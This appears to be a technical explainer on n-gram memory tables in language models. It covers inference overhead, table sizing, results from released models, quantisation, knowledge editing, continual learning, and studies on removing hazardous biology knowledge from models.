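A result from Qwen Team weakens this explanation. In their model, a table lowered the loss from 1.585 to between 1.541 and 1.544 wherever they put it, from layer 1 to layer 25. If the main benefit were saving work in the early layers, a table in layer 25 should have helped much less. But the model had the same loss with a table in layer 25 as with one in layer 2, and its average benchmark score was only half a point lower.

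### Fetching the rows in advance

The rows depend only on the text, so the program can copy them from ordinary memory while the GPU computes the first block, even when the model has just generated the newest token.

Each token needs 16 rows of 160 numbers, or 5 KB at 16 bits per number. That is about a millionth of the size of its chosen experts in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next.

*Pooling Engram Conditional Memory in Large Language Models using CXL* (Ma, Ma and colleagues, 2026) calculates how fast a 32-billion-parameter model on four GPUs must read its Engram tables. At 70,000 tokens per second, two Engram layers need only 0.7 GB per second, while the link to ordinary memory can carry 64 GB per second. Time is the tighter limit, because one step takes 3.6 milliseconds over 64 layers, so a table in layer 2 has to deliver its rows in about 56 microseconds. Fetching the rows from another server's memory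 over a network took far longer than reading them from local memory. A pool of memory shared through CXL, a faster type of link, came close to local speed.

| Model | GPU | Tokens per second without a table | With a table in ordinary memory | Loss of speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B (Cheng and colleagues) | H800 | 9,032 | 8,858 | 1.9% |
| 8B (Cheng and colleagues) | H800 | 6,316 | 6,140 | 2.8% |
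| 4B (Ma and colleagues) | L20 | 6,184 | 5,684 | 8.1% |
| 8B (Ma and colleagues) | L20 | 4,186 | 3,910 | 6.6% |

Cheng and colleagues used a table of 100 billion parameters, which would not fit on the GPU. Ma and colleagues had no trained Engram model, so they ran the lookup and its arithmetic and discarded the result. Their higher overhead may come from the slower GPU or from less polished software. Either way, the overhead is small for that many extra weights, and operators already run the released models with the tables in ordinary memory. The guide to running DeepSeek's model with vLLM, a popular program for serving language models (vLLM's *deepseek-ai/DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash*), recommends this on several types of GPU and reports that the output does not change.

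The drawback is that the rows depend on the exact words, whereas a product-key memory's query can reflect all the text so far. The program reads the rows for "Alexander the Great" only where those words appear together. For a question about the most famous son of Philip of Macedon, it reads other rows, and the model has to identify Alexander without the rows for his name. Once the model has written the name in its reasoning, the program can read the right rows.

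### How much of the model should be a table?

Cheng and colleagues tested how best to divide the weights that a given token does not use. They kept the total and activated parameter counts fixed, at a ratio of ten to one, and moved weights from idle experts into an Engram table. Moving 20% to 25% of these weights worked best. In a model with 9.9 billion parameters, the loss fell from 1.7248 with experts alone to 1.7109.

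Once they had moved about 60%, the model was no better than one with experts alone, and moving more made it worse. A table can't take over the experts' whole job because a row adds the same vector every time, which the gate can only scale, whereas an expert computes something new from the token's current vector.

The Qwen team repeated the experiment with their own training recipe. They also found the lowest loss with 25% of the parameters in the table, but the gain was only 0.005 nats (1.202 to 1.197), and benchmark scores showed no clear improvement. Adding idle experts to DeepSeek's dense model had lowered its loss by 0.134 nats, far more than swapping some of those experts for a table did.

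DeepSeek then trained two larger models on the same text as MoE-27B from the section on mixtures of experts. Engram-27B has the same number of total and activated parameters as MoE-27B, but it replaces 17 of the 72 routed experts per layer with tables totaling 5.7 billion parameters. Engram-40B has the same experts as Engram-27B and tables with 18.5 billion parameters.

| | MoE-27B | Engram-27B | Engram-40B |
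|---|---|---|---|
| Validation loss (nats) | 1.634 | 1.622 | 1.610 |
| PopQA (mostly obscure facts) | 19.2% | 19.4% | 21.2% |
| TriviaQA (trivia from memory) | 48.8% | 50.7% | 51.8% |
| MMLU (general knowledge exam) | 57.4% | 60.4% | 60.6% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 70.1% | 73.8% | 76.4% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning) | 50.9% | 55.9% | 57.5% |
| GSM8K (school arithmetic) | 58.4% | 60.6% | 62.6% |
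| HumanEval (coding) | 37.8% | 40.8% | 38.4% |

The abstract gives the MMLU gain as 3.4 points, but the paper's table shows 3.0. The 3.4 matches the gain on MMLU-Redux, a corrected version of the exam.

Engram-27B gained five points on reasoning but almost nothing on PopQA, where 0.2 points is about 30 of 14,267 questions. This is odd for a design meant to store facts. One explanation is that the tables do free the other layers for reasoning. Another is that the tables had too little training, since a row is updated only when one of its phrases appears, and obscure names are rare. Cheng and colleagues suspect undertraining in the larger model, whose lead in training loss was still growing when training ended.

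Tables also seem to help with long texts. After the same extra training on long documents, Engram-27B scored 97.0 on a test of finding several hidden items in 32,000 tokens, against 84.2 for the mixture. The comparison used an earlier copy of Engram-27B whose loss matched the finished mixture's, so the gain does not come from a better starting point. But *Memory Is Not Always Needed* (2026), which Chen and colleagues cite, found that such tables help on some scientific reasoning problems and hurt on others.

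### Tables in released models

Alibaba's Qwen team released Qwen3.8-Flash-Next in August 2026 as a preview of its next generation of models, according to The Next Web's *Qwen4’s architecture is here early, firing 6B parameters out of 125B* (2026). DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash followed on September 9.

| | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash-Next |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters outside the tables | 552 billion | 125 billion |
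| Parameters in the tables | 196.6 billion | 51.2 billion |
| Length of phrases | 2, 3 and 4 tokens | 2 and 3 tokens |
| Blocks with a table | 2nd and 15th | 2nd |
| Rows in total | 768 million | 320 million |
| Numbers per row | 256 | 160 |
| Rows read per token | 48 | 16 |
| Size of the tables at 8 bits | 203 GB | 51 GB |
| Share of the model file | 40% | 28% |

The tables hold about 27% of the weights that are idle for any given token in DeepSeek's model and about 30% in Qwen's, both slightly above the share that worked best in the experiments. Alibaba's Qwen4-35B-A3B has 20.5 billion table parameters in addition to 35 billion others. LongCat-Flash-Lite, from the Chinese company Meituan, has 31.4 billion table parameters.

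The two teams disagree on details. DeepSeek merges variants of a token, a step that Cheng and colleagues had found to be one of the three most useful parts of the design. Qwen Team saw no consistent gain from merging and hashes the original tokens. It also found one table layer enough, while DeepSeek uses two. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), the model's technical report, explains that the two layers were placed to balance memory use during training.

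### When a bigger table stops helping

A larger table adds almost no arithmetic, so a designer might keep enlarging it. Cheng and colleagues attached tables of up to 13 billion parameters to a model with 3 billion, and the loss fell steadily as the tables grew. Qwen Team saw the same trend in the loss but also measured benchmark scores. The first column of the next table gives the size of the n-gram table as a multiple of the model's 250,000-token vocabulary.

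| Table size | Loss (nats) | MMLU | GSM8K | C-Eval (Chinese exam) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No table | 1.585 | 62.8% | 59.2% | 66.9% |
| 20 times | 1.553 | 64.1% | 65.1% | 71.8% |
| 50 times | 1.541 | 64.7% | 64.0% | 72.1% |
| 100 times | 1.534 | 64.7% | 63.1% | 73.8% |
| 200 times | 1.526 | 64.9% | 63.0% | 74.9% |

Going from no table to a fairly small one brings most of the benefit on MMLU and all of it on arithmetic. Enlarging the table further lowers the loss by another 0.027 nats, but the arithmetic score drops by two points and only the Chinese exam scores keep improving. Better guesses at set phrases and common names lower the average loss, but the exams don't test most of those phrases and names.

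None of the benchmarks in this experiment is an open trivia quiz, though, so it doesn't test whether the bigger tables hold more rare facts. DeepSeek's results suggest they might, since going from 5.7 to 18.5 billion table parameters raised PopQA by 1.8 points but MMLU by only 0.2.

### The simpler relative: one row per token

Google's Gemma 3n models for phones (2025) use per-layer embeddings, which are tables indexed by a single token. Every layer has its own short vector for each token in the vocabulary, and a program can keep these vectors outside fast memory, as with n-gram rows. (Chen and colleagues use the same name for the table in Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, although its rows depend on two or three tokens.)

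A single-token table gives each token its own row, so it needs no hashing. But it can't grow very large. With 250,000 tokens, 48 layers and 256 numbers per row, it has 3.1 billion parameters, about 6% as many as Qwen's n-gram table. It also uses the same row for "Wales" after "Princess of" as after "New South", so it can hold little about names that take several tokens.

Apple's MemoryLLM (2026) turns the feed-forward layers into single-token tables. Each feed-forward layer receives the token's initial embedding instead of the current residual stream. Its output then depends only on the token, so a program can compute the output once for every token in the vocabulary and store it. For a model with a width of 2,048 and a vocabulary of 250,000 tokens, each layer's table holds 512 million numbers. An ordinary feed-forward layer of that width has about 34 million weights, but it uses all of them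 for each token, while the program reads only 2,048 numbers from the table.

MemoryLLM's feed-forward layers see one token at a time, without context, so they can't look up the properties of "Alexander the Great" from the full name, as Meng and colleagues think ordinary feed-forward layers do. Apple's researchers found that MemoryLLM performed worse than a normal transformer. Their Flex-MemoryLLM variant closes part of the gap by letting some feed-forward weights work on the current vector again.

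### What zeroing a table shows

To see what the tables contribute, researchers set every row to zero and test the model again. When Chen and colleagues did this, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's score on PopQA fell by 36.8 points, from 52.4% to 15.6%, and Qwen3.8-Flash-Next's fell by 12.9 points, from 39.6% to 26.7%. On TriviaQA, whose questions cover better-known things, the DeepSeek model's score fell by 14.4 points and the Qwen model's by 9.7.

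*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* repeated the test with fewer PopQA questions and different prompts:

| Model | PopQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 44.2% → 20.9% | 88.2% → 82.2% | 96.4% → 95.8% |
| Qwen3.8-Flash-Next | 36.3% → 26.6% | 86.8% → 85.9% | 87.6% → 83.0% |
| LongCat-Flash-Lite | 26.6% → 11.8% | 80.8% → 28.5% | 90.8% → 13.0% |

DeepSeek's and Qwen's models lose obscure facts without their tables but can still do arithmetic. This isn't good evidence that the tables store the facts, because a model can also lose an ability that its tables don't contain. LongCat-Flash-Lite can barely do school arithmetic without its tables, yet rows chosen by the last few tokens can't contain the steps of a calculation. More likely, its other layers trained with the tables' output always present and break down without it.

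A model trained with a table from the start also gains little by storing the same facts in its experts. Zeroing the table therefore measures how much the finished model relies on it, and that loss may be far larger than what a model trained without a table would lack.

Removing the tables from a trained model can lower its score far more than training without them. With its tables zeroed, Engram-27B kept 29% of its TriviaQA score, which would be about 15% of the questions. MoE-27B, which was trained without a table, answered 48.8%, and even the dense model with 4.1 billion parameters answered 33.0%. Cheng and colleagues conclude from Engram-27B's collapse that the tables are its main store of factual knowledge. That may be true of this model, but training without tables lowered the score by only 1.9 points.

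The same reasoning applies to the 36.8-point drop in DeepSeek's large model. The proper comparison would be with the same model trained without tables, which would be very expensive, and the result would depend on whether that model got 197 billion more expert weights to replace the tables. Qwen's model may have dropped less because its experts learned more of the same facts, so the smaller drop doesn't show that its table holds a third as many facts as DeepSeek's.

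The zeroing results show that someone short of memory can't leave the tables out of a released model if they need it to recall facts. They might be able to if the facts are in the prompt, since Engram-27B kept 81% to 93% of its reading comprehension scores with the tables zeroed.

### Storing the tables in fewer bits

Leaving the tables out does too much damage, so the alternative is to make them smaller. On a server with eight GPUs, DeepSeek's tables take up 23.6 GiB of each GPU's memory, leaving one-ninth as much room for the key-value cache as when the tables are in ordinary memory, where they take up 189 GiB.

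*N-Gram Memories at Two Bits* compresses each row separately, so a program can read one row without decoding its neighbours. It stores the row as a path through a fixed network of states, where each step produces the next two numbers, whereas plain rounding handles each number independently. The encoder searches for a path whose numbers are close to those in the original row. The path takes two bits per number, and one 16-bit scale restores the row's original magnitude. This shrinks a DeepSeek row from 264 bytes to 66.

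| Format of DeepSeek's tables | Size | PopQA | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original, 8 bits | 203 GB | 44.2% | 97.6% |
| Plain rounding, 3 bits | 86 GB | 43.9% | 98.2% |
| Plain rounding, 2 bits | 61 GB | 43.1% | 96.3% |
| Path code, 2 bits | 51 GB | 43.7% | 97.6% |
| Path code, 1.5 bits | 38 GB | 42.3% | 95.7% |

Differences of about half a point are probably noise. On four GPUs with the tables in GPU memory, the two-bit version cut the time to read eight prompts of 4,096 tokens from 65 seconds to 13, because the original had almost filled the memory. On eight GPUs, which had enough free memory for both versions, the speeds were nearly the same.

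Storing the table at one-bit precision mostly reduces accuracy on rare facts. Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's PopQA score dropped by 6.2 points on the least popular quarter of subjects and by 1.5 on the most popular quarter. Storing the most-used rows more precisely, as recommendation systems do, worked worse than choosing rows at random.

The gate multiplies a row's rounding error along with its contents. It was 0.035 at "The" and about 0.25 at "Pianoplayers", so an error of the same size is about seven times as large when it reaches the residual stream at the rare name. Across 4,000 questions, the most common rows in one set of tables served 32% of the lookups but accounted for 4% of the expected error.

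Chen and colleagues therefore use the gate to choose the precision. Their program keeps a one-bit version of every row in GPU memory and calculates the gates from it. These gates have correlations of at least 0.989 with the original ones. The program then fetches more bits from ordinary memory for the lookups that matter most, which are mainly those with large gates. In both DeepSeek's and Qwen's models, the PopQA score was within 0.2 points of the original when the program read an average of 2.1 bits per number, and about one point lower at 1.5 bits.

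This cuts the memory that DeepSeek's tables need on each of eight GPUs from 23.6 to 3.0 GiB, and the server processes 11% to 31% more tokens per second than with the full tables in GPU memory. Moving the full tables to ordinary memory gives about the same speed as this method, but takes 189 GiB of ordinary memory instead of 26 to 49 GiB.

Other designs start training with a smaller table. Chen and colleagues cite TN-gram, which builds its rows from components shared between phrases of different lengths and matches Engram's loss with 20% to 27% fewer table parameters. These redesigned tables have been tested only in models with up to 8 billion parameters, which are smaller than the released models.

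## What happens to editing, removing and adding knowledge?

If a model keeps facts in separate slots or rows, changing one fact should leave the others unchanged. This mostly works for facts added after training. Researchers have written thousands of new facts into n-gram tables with little damage to the rest of the model, provided that the edits cover several ways of phrasing each fact. Removing what a model learned in its original training works much less well, because that knowledge is usually stored in several places.

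### Training only the slots a fact uses

Training a finished model on new text tends to damage its existing knowledge, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. An ordinary feed-forward layer uses the same weights for every token, so any update can affect any fact.

Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, updated a product-key memory instead. Their model had 1.3 billion parameters and a memory of one million slots in place of its middle feed-forward layer. For each batch of new text, the program scores every slot:

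score = (share of the batch's reads that go to the slot) × ln(1,001 ÷ (1 + number of ordinary batches that read the slot))

The ordinary batches are 1,000 samples of general web text. If the model reads a slot on all 1,000, the logarithm in that slot's score is zero, so the program does not train the slot, however often the model reads it on the new text. If the model reads the slot on only nine, the logarithm is about 4.6. The program trains the 500 slots with the highest scores and freezes the rest of the model.

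Lin and colleagues taught the model 1,000 trivia facts, one after another, then tested it on other facts using Natural Questions. Its score fell by 11%. The score fell by 89% with full fine-tuning, which trains all the weights of an ordinary model, and by 71% with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added weights. These drops are relative to a low starting score, about 0.14 out of 1 for the ordinary model.

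The memory alone does not prevent forgetting. When the researchers trained every slot that the model read while processing the new text, the model forgot more, probably because some of those slots also help with grammar and general word prediction.

Most released models have no memory layer, so later studies add one to a finished model. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) reports fast learning with minimal forgetting this way. *Sparse Memory Finetuning as a Low-Forgetting Alternative to LoRA and Full Finetuning* found more of a trade-off when it trained a Qwen model on medical exam questions:

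| Method | Medical questions | Perplexity on Wikipedia text | TriviaQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full fine-tuning | 39.8% | 18.9 | 16.3% |
| LoRA | 39.0% | 15.5 | 19.3% |
| Memory in place of a feed-forward layer | 35.5% | 16.5 | 20.7% |
| Memory added beside the layer | 34.6% | 12.8 | 25.5% |

Before training, the model had a perplexity of about 13.1 and a TriviaQA score of about 25.6%. With the memory added, it forgot almost nothing but learned the least. Another version of the added memory reached 36.9% on the medical questions, still below LoRA. When the memory replaced a feed-forward layer, the TriviaQA score fell by five points, and the swap itself may have caused much of that drop.

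### Editing experts

Experts are much larger units than slots, and they are harder to edit than an ordinary feed-forward layer. *Scalable Knowledge Editing for Mixture-of-Experts LLMs via Tensor-Structured Updates* (2026) describes a mixture-of-experts layer as many associative memories, which the router combines differently for each token. Gu, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MoEEdit*, identify three problems with editing such a layer:

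- Solving for all the experts at once takes too much computation. The work grows with the cube of the number of experts, so 128 experts need about two million times as much as one.
- Several experts produce each output together (eight in Qwen3-30B-A3B), so the effect of changing one depends on its weight in the sum and on what the others add.
- The edit changes the vector that later routers receive, and they may then send the token to different experts.

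Their editor changes one expert at a time. It first records the expert's neuron activations on texts that should stay the same, then allows only updates that produce roughly zero when applied to those activations. The expert's output on those texts therefore barely changes, which also keeps later routing stable. This protection is limited to what the recorded texts cover. ROME similarly keeps an edit's effect on other activations small, but less strictly.

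### Which rows hold the fact?

N-gram tables raise different problems. Kellogg (2026), in *Qwen4’s 35B is really about 55B*, gives the example of a company that starts sending returned goods to Dock 3. Suppose an editor changes the rows that the model reads at the end of "Which dock handles returns", such as the row for "handles returns". If a worker then asks "Where should I send a return", the model may still name the old dock, because this question ends in "a return" and the editor didn't change that row. The editor could change it too, but the model also reads it in unrelated sentences such as "She bought a return ticket".

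*User as Engram* (2026) measured the first problem with only four facts and five rewordings of each. Writing a fact at one phrasing gave the right answer for half of the rewordings, mostly those that ended in the same words. Writing it at all five gave the right answer every time, but that only shows that the edits worked for the phrasings where the researchers had made them.

Cai, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *EngramEdit*, address both problems:

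1. The model writes four rewordings of the fact.
2. The program looks for a single vector that, when added to the table's output at the end of the subject's name, makes the model give the new answer in all five phrasings.
3. It spreads this change over the rows that the phrasings read, with a higher penalty for changing rows that belong to short or common phrases.

Suppose the model reads three rows for a phrasing, one each for its last two, three and four tokens, with penalties of 0.4, 0.1 and 0.05. The solution that minimises the squared error plus the penalties puts 7% of the change in the first row, 30% in the second and 60% in the third. Most of the edit therefore goes into the four-token row, which the model is least likely to read for unrelated text.

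Cai and colleagues made 2,000 edits to LongCat-Flash-Lite, using invented facts such as that the French actress Danielle Darrieux's mother tongue was English. The next table shows how often the model gave the correct answer a higher probability than the wrong one. The correct answer is the invented one for edited subjects and the original one for other subjects.

| What the method changed | Phrasing used in the edit | New phrasings | Similar questions about other subjects |
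|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 11.2% | 86.8% |
| Experts, by fine-tuning | 94.9% | 63.6% | 43.8% |
| Experts, with Gu and colleagues' editor | 99.1% | 67.1% | 63.5% |
| Table rows, one phrasing, by fine-tuning | 99.0% | 59.1% | 85.2% |
| Table rows, five phrasings, with Cai and colleagues' method | 99.5% | 97.0% | 85.2% |

Editing the rows did almost no harm to answers to similar questions, unlike editing the experts. Most of the improvement on new phrasings came from the rewordings, since simple fine-tuning of the rows reached 90.7% with the same five phrasings. Long names also help, because the rows for their last tokens are the same in any sentence, whereas the row for a short name like "Alex" depends on the word before it, as in "of Alex".

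The results were less clear on a second set of edits that used ordinary questions and answers. After 2,000 edits to the rows, the model wrongly answered about one in eight of the unrelated questions it had previously answered correctly. Gu and colleagues' editor, which changes experts, caused fewer than half as many of these errors.

Cai and colleagues also avoid part of the problem of shared rows. They leave the model's hashed tables unchanged and store each update separately under its exact phrase, so two phrases that happen to share a row do not share an update. This makes the edits easy to undo. Switching off the updates for a fact, fewer than five on average, reversed 89% of the successful answers, while switching off the same number of other updates reversed none.

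An edited fact helps only once its words appear in the text. In one test, the researchers changed Fernando Santos's citizenship to British and the United Kingdom's head of state to Emmerson Mnangagwa, then asked for the head of state of Santos's country. The question doesn't name the country, so the model has to write "United Kingdom" before the program can read the second edit. Across 3,000 such cases, the edited model got 6% right when it answered directly and 25% when it reasoned in writing first. The best rival method reached about 9% with written reasoning.

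### Seven languages in a row

A developer who keeps updating a model needs to avoid lasting damage from the accumulated updates. *Representation Drift in Continual Learning* (Wu, 2026) tested three update methods for such damage by teaching Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to inflect words in seven languages, one after another. The first method trained only the table rows used for each language's examples, 0.2% of the table in total. The second kept training the same LoRA adapter, and the third trained a new adapter for each language and merged it into the model's weights.

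| Test | Before | Table rows only | One LoRA adapter | New adapter for each language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New languages, each tested right after training | | 63.2% | 75.9% | 75.0% |
| New languages, all tested at the end | | 56.9% | 65.8% | 69.0% |
| Maths | 55.5% | 53.1% | 25.0% | 73.4% |
| Programming | 79.7% | 85.9% | 81.3% | 85.9% |

Updating only the table kept the model's maths and programming ability roughly intact, but the model learned the languages less well. In Northern Sami, it got 13 of 64 test words right, against 31 or 32 with LoRA. These words did not appear in training, so the model had to apply a pattern to them, and a table indexed by exact tokens is poorly suited to storing patterns. LoRA also trained far more weights.

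Every example used the same prompt format, so training on each new language overwrote table rows that the earlier ones used. Loss on the earlier languages rose by 0.31 nats, about as much as with the single adapter (0.30) and about twice as much as with merged adapters (0.16).

Wu recommends writing new knowledge only into the table. With this method, the model's internal vectors for maths problems moved by about 25% after the first language and hardly moved further, whereas with the single adapter the change grew to 97%. But the merged adapters learned more and did at least as well on the old abilities, even though they moved the vectors by 64%. Part of their gain in maths may come from format, because the scoring program could read the final answer more often. The case for the table therefore depends on what happens after many more updates, and this experiment had only seven tasks in one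 order, with one training run per method.

### Cutting out unwanted knowledge

Developers may want a model to lose some knowledge, such as how to make dangerous pathogens. Most removal methods adjust the existing weights, and further training often brings the knowledge back. An alternative is to gather the knowledge in chosen weights and then delete those weights.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, did this with biology in a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. They reserved 64 of the 4,096 neurons in each feed-forward layer and one of the 32 attention heads. Text labelled as biology updated only the reserved weights. For a tenth of the other text, they set those weights to zero, so the rest of the model learned to work without them. The remaining text trained the whole model normally. After training, they set the reserved weights to zero permanently.

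Removing the biology reduced the model's general knowledge by about as much as training with 5% less compute would have. The researchers then trained the model on a mixture of biology and other text, and it regained the biology in 350 steps, as many as a model that had never seen articles on biology, medicine, chemistry or the environment. A model that had unlearned biology with RMU, a method that pushes its internal vectors for unwanted text in a random direction, needed 50. The 350 steps contained 92 million biology tokens, about two thirds as many as the original training set. These models are small, and the study measured only loss, so it does not show whether a large model would lose a dangerous skill.

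*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026) reports that, at several model sizes, removable modules work nearly as well as leaving the unwanted data out of training, and need only a single training run. Both approaches have to be used from the beginning of training.

Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, start from a finished mixture of experts. They add eight experts to each layer, copied from those used most for hazardous text relative to ordinary text. Hazardous text then trains only the new experts, and ordinary text runs without them. They then remove the new experts and apply a light version of RMU to the remaining weights. The table shows results for the model Intern-S2 on WMDP-Bio, a test of hazardous biology knowledge on which guessing scores 25%, and on MMLU, a general exam.

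| Stage | WMDP-Bio | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 83.4% | 85.0% |
| After moving knowledge into the new experts | 79.4% | 83.2% |
| After cutting them out | 64.3% | 82.3% |
| After RMU on the remaining weights | 29.6% | 81.0% |
| After 250 million tokens of ordinary fine-tuning | 55.0% | 82.5% |

Removing the new experts lowered the score by 15 points, and RMU lowered it by another 35, so the original weights still held much of the knowledge. Putting the experts back after RMU raised the score to 61.9%, so they held much of it too. Across the three models in the study, most of the MMLU loss was in biology and health subjects.

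Fine-tuning restored less of the knowledge than it did in a model treated with RMU alone, whose score rose from 37.4% to 82.0%. On Qwen3.5, the score rose from 32.4% to 42.8%, compared with 44.1% to 78.3% with RMU alone. However, the new experts were present during this fine-tuning and absorbed part of the hazardous learning before the researchers removed them again. The public version lacks those experts, so this comparison does not show how quickly someone who downloads it could restore the knowledge.

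For now, an n-gram table is a good place to add or correct facts, but deleting from it is not a reliable way to remove them from a model, even though the rows for a name are known. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next kept two thirds of its PopQA score with its whole table set to zero, so deleting a few rows would probably leave much of the model's knowledge about a person in its experts.
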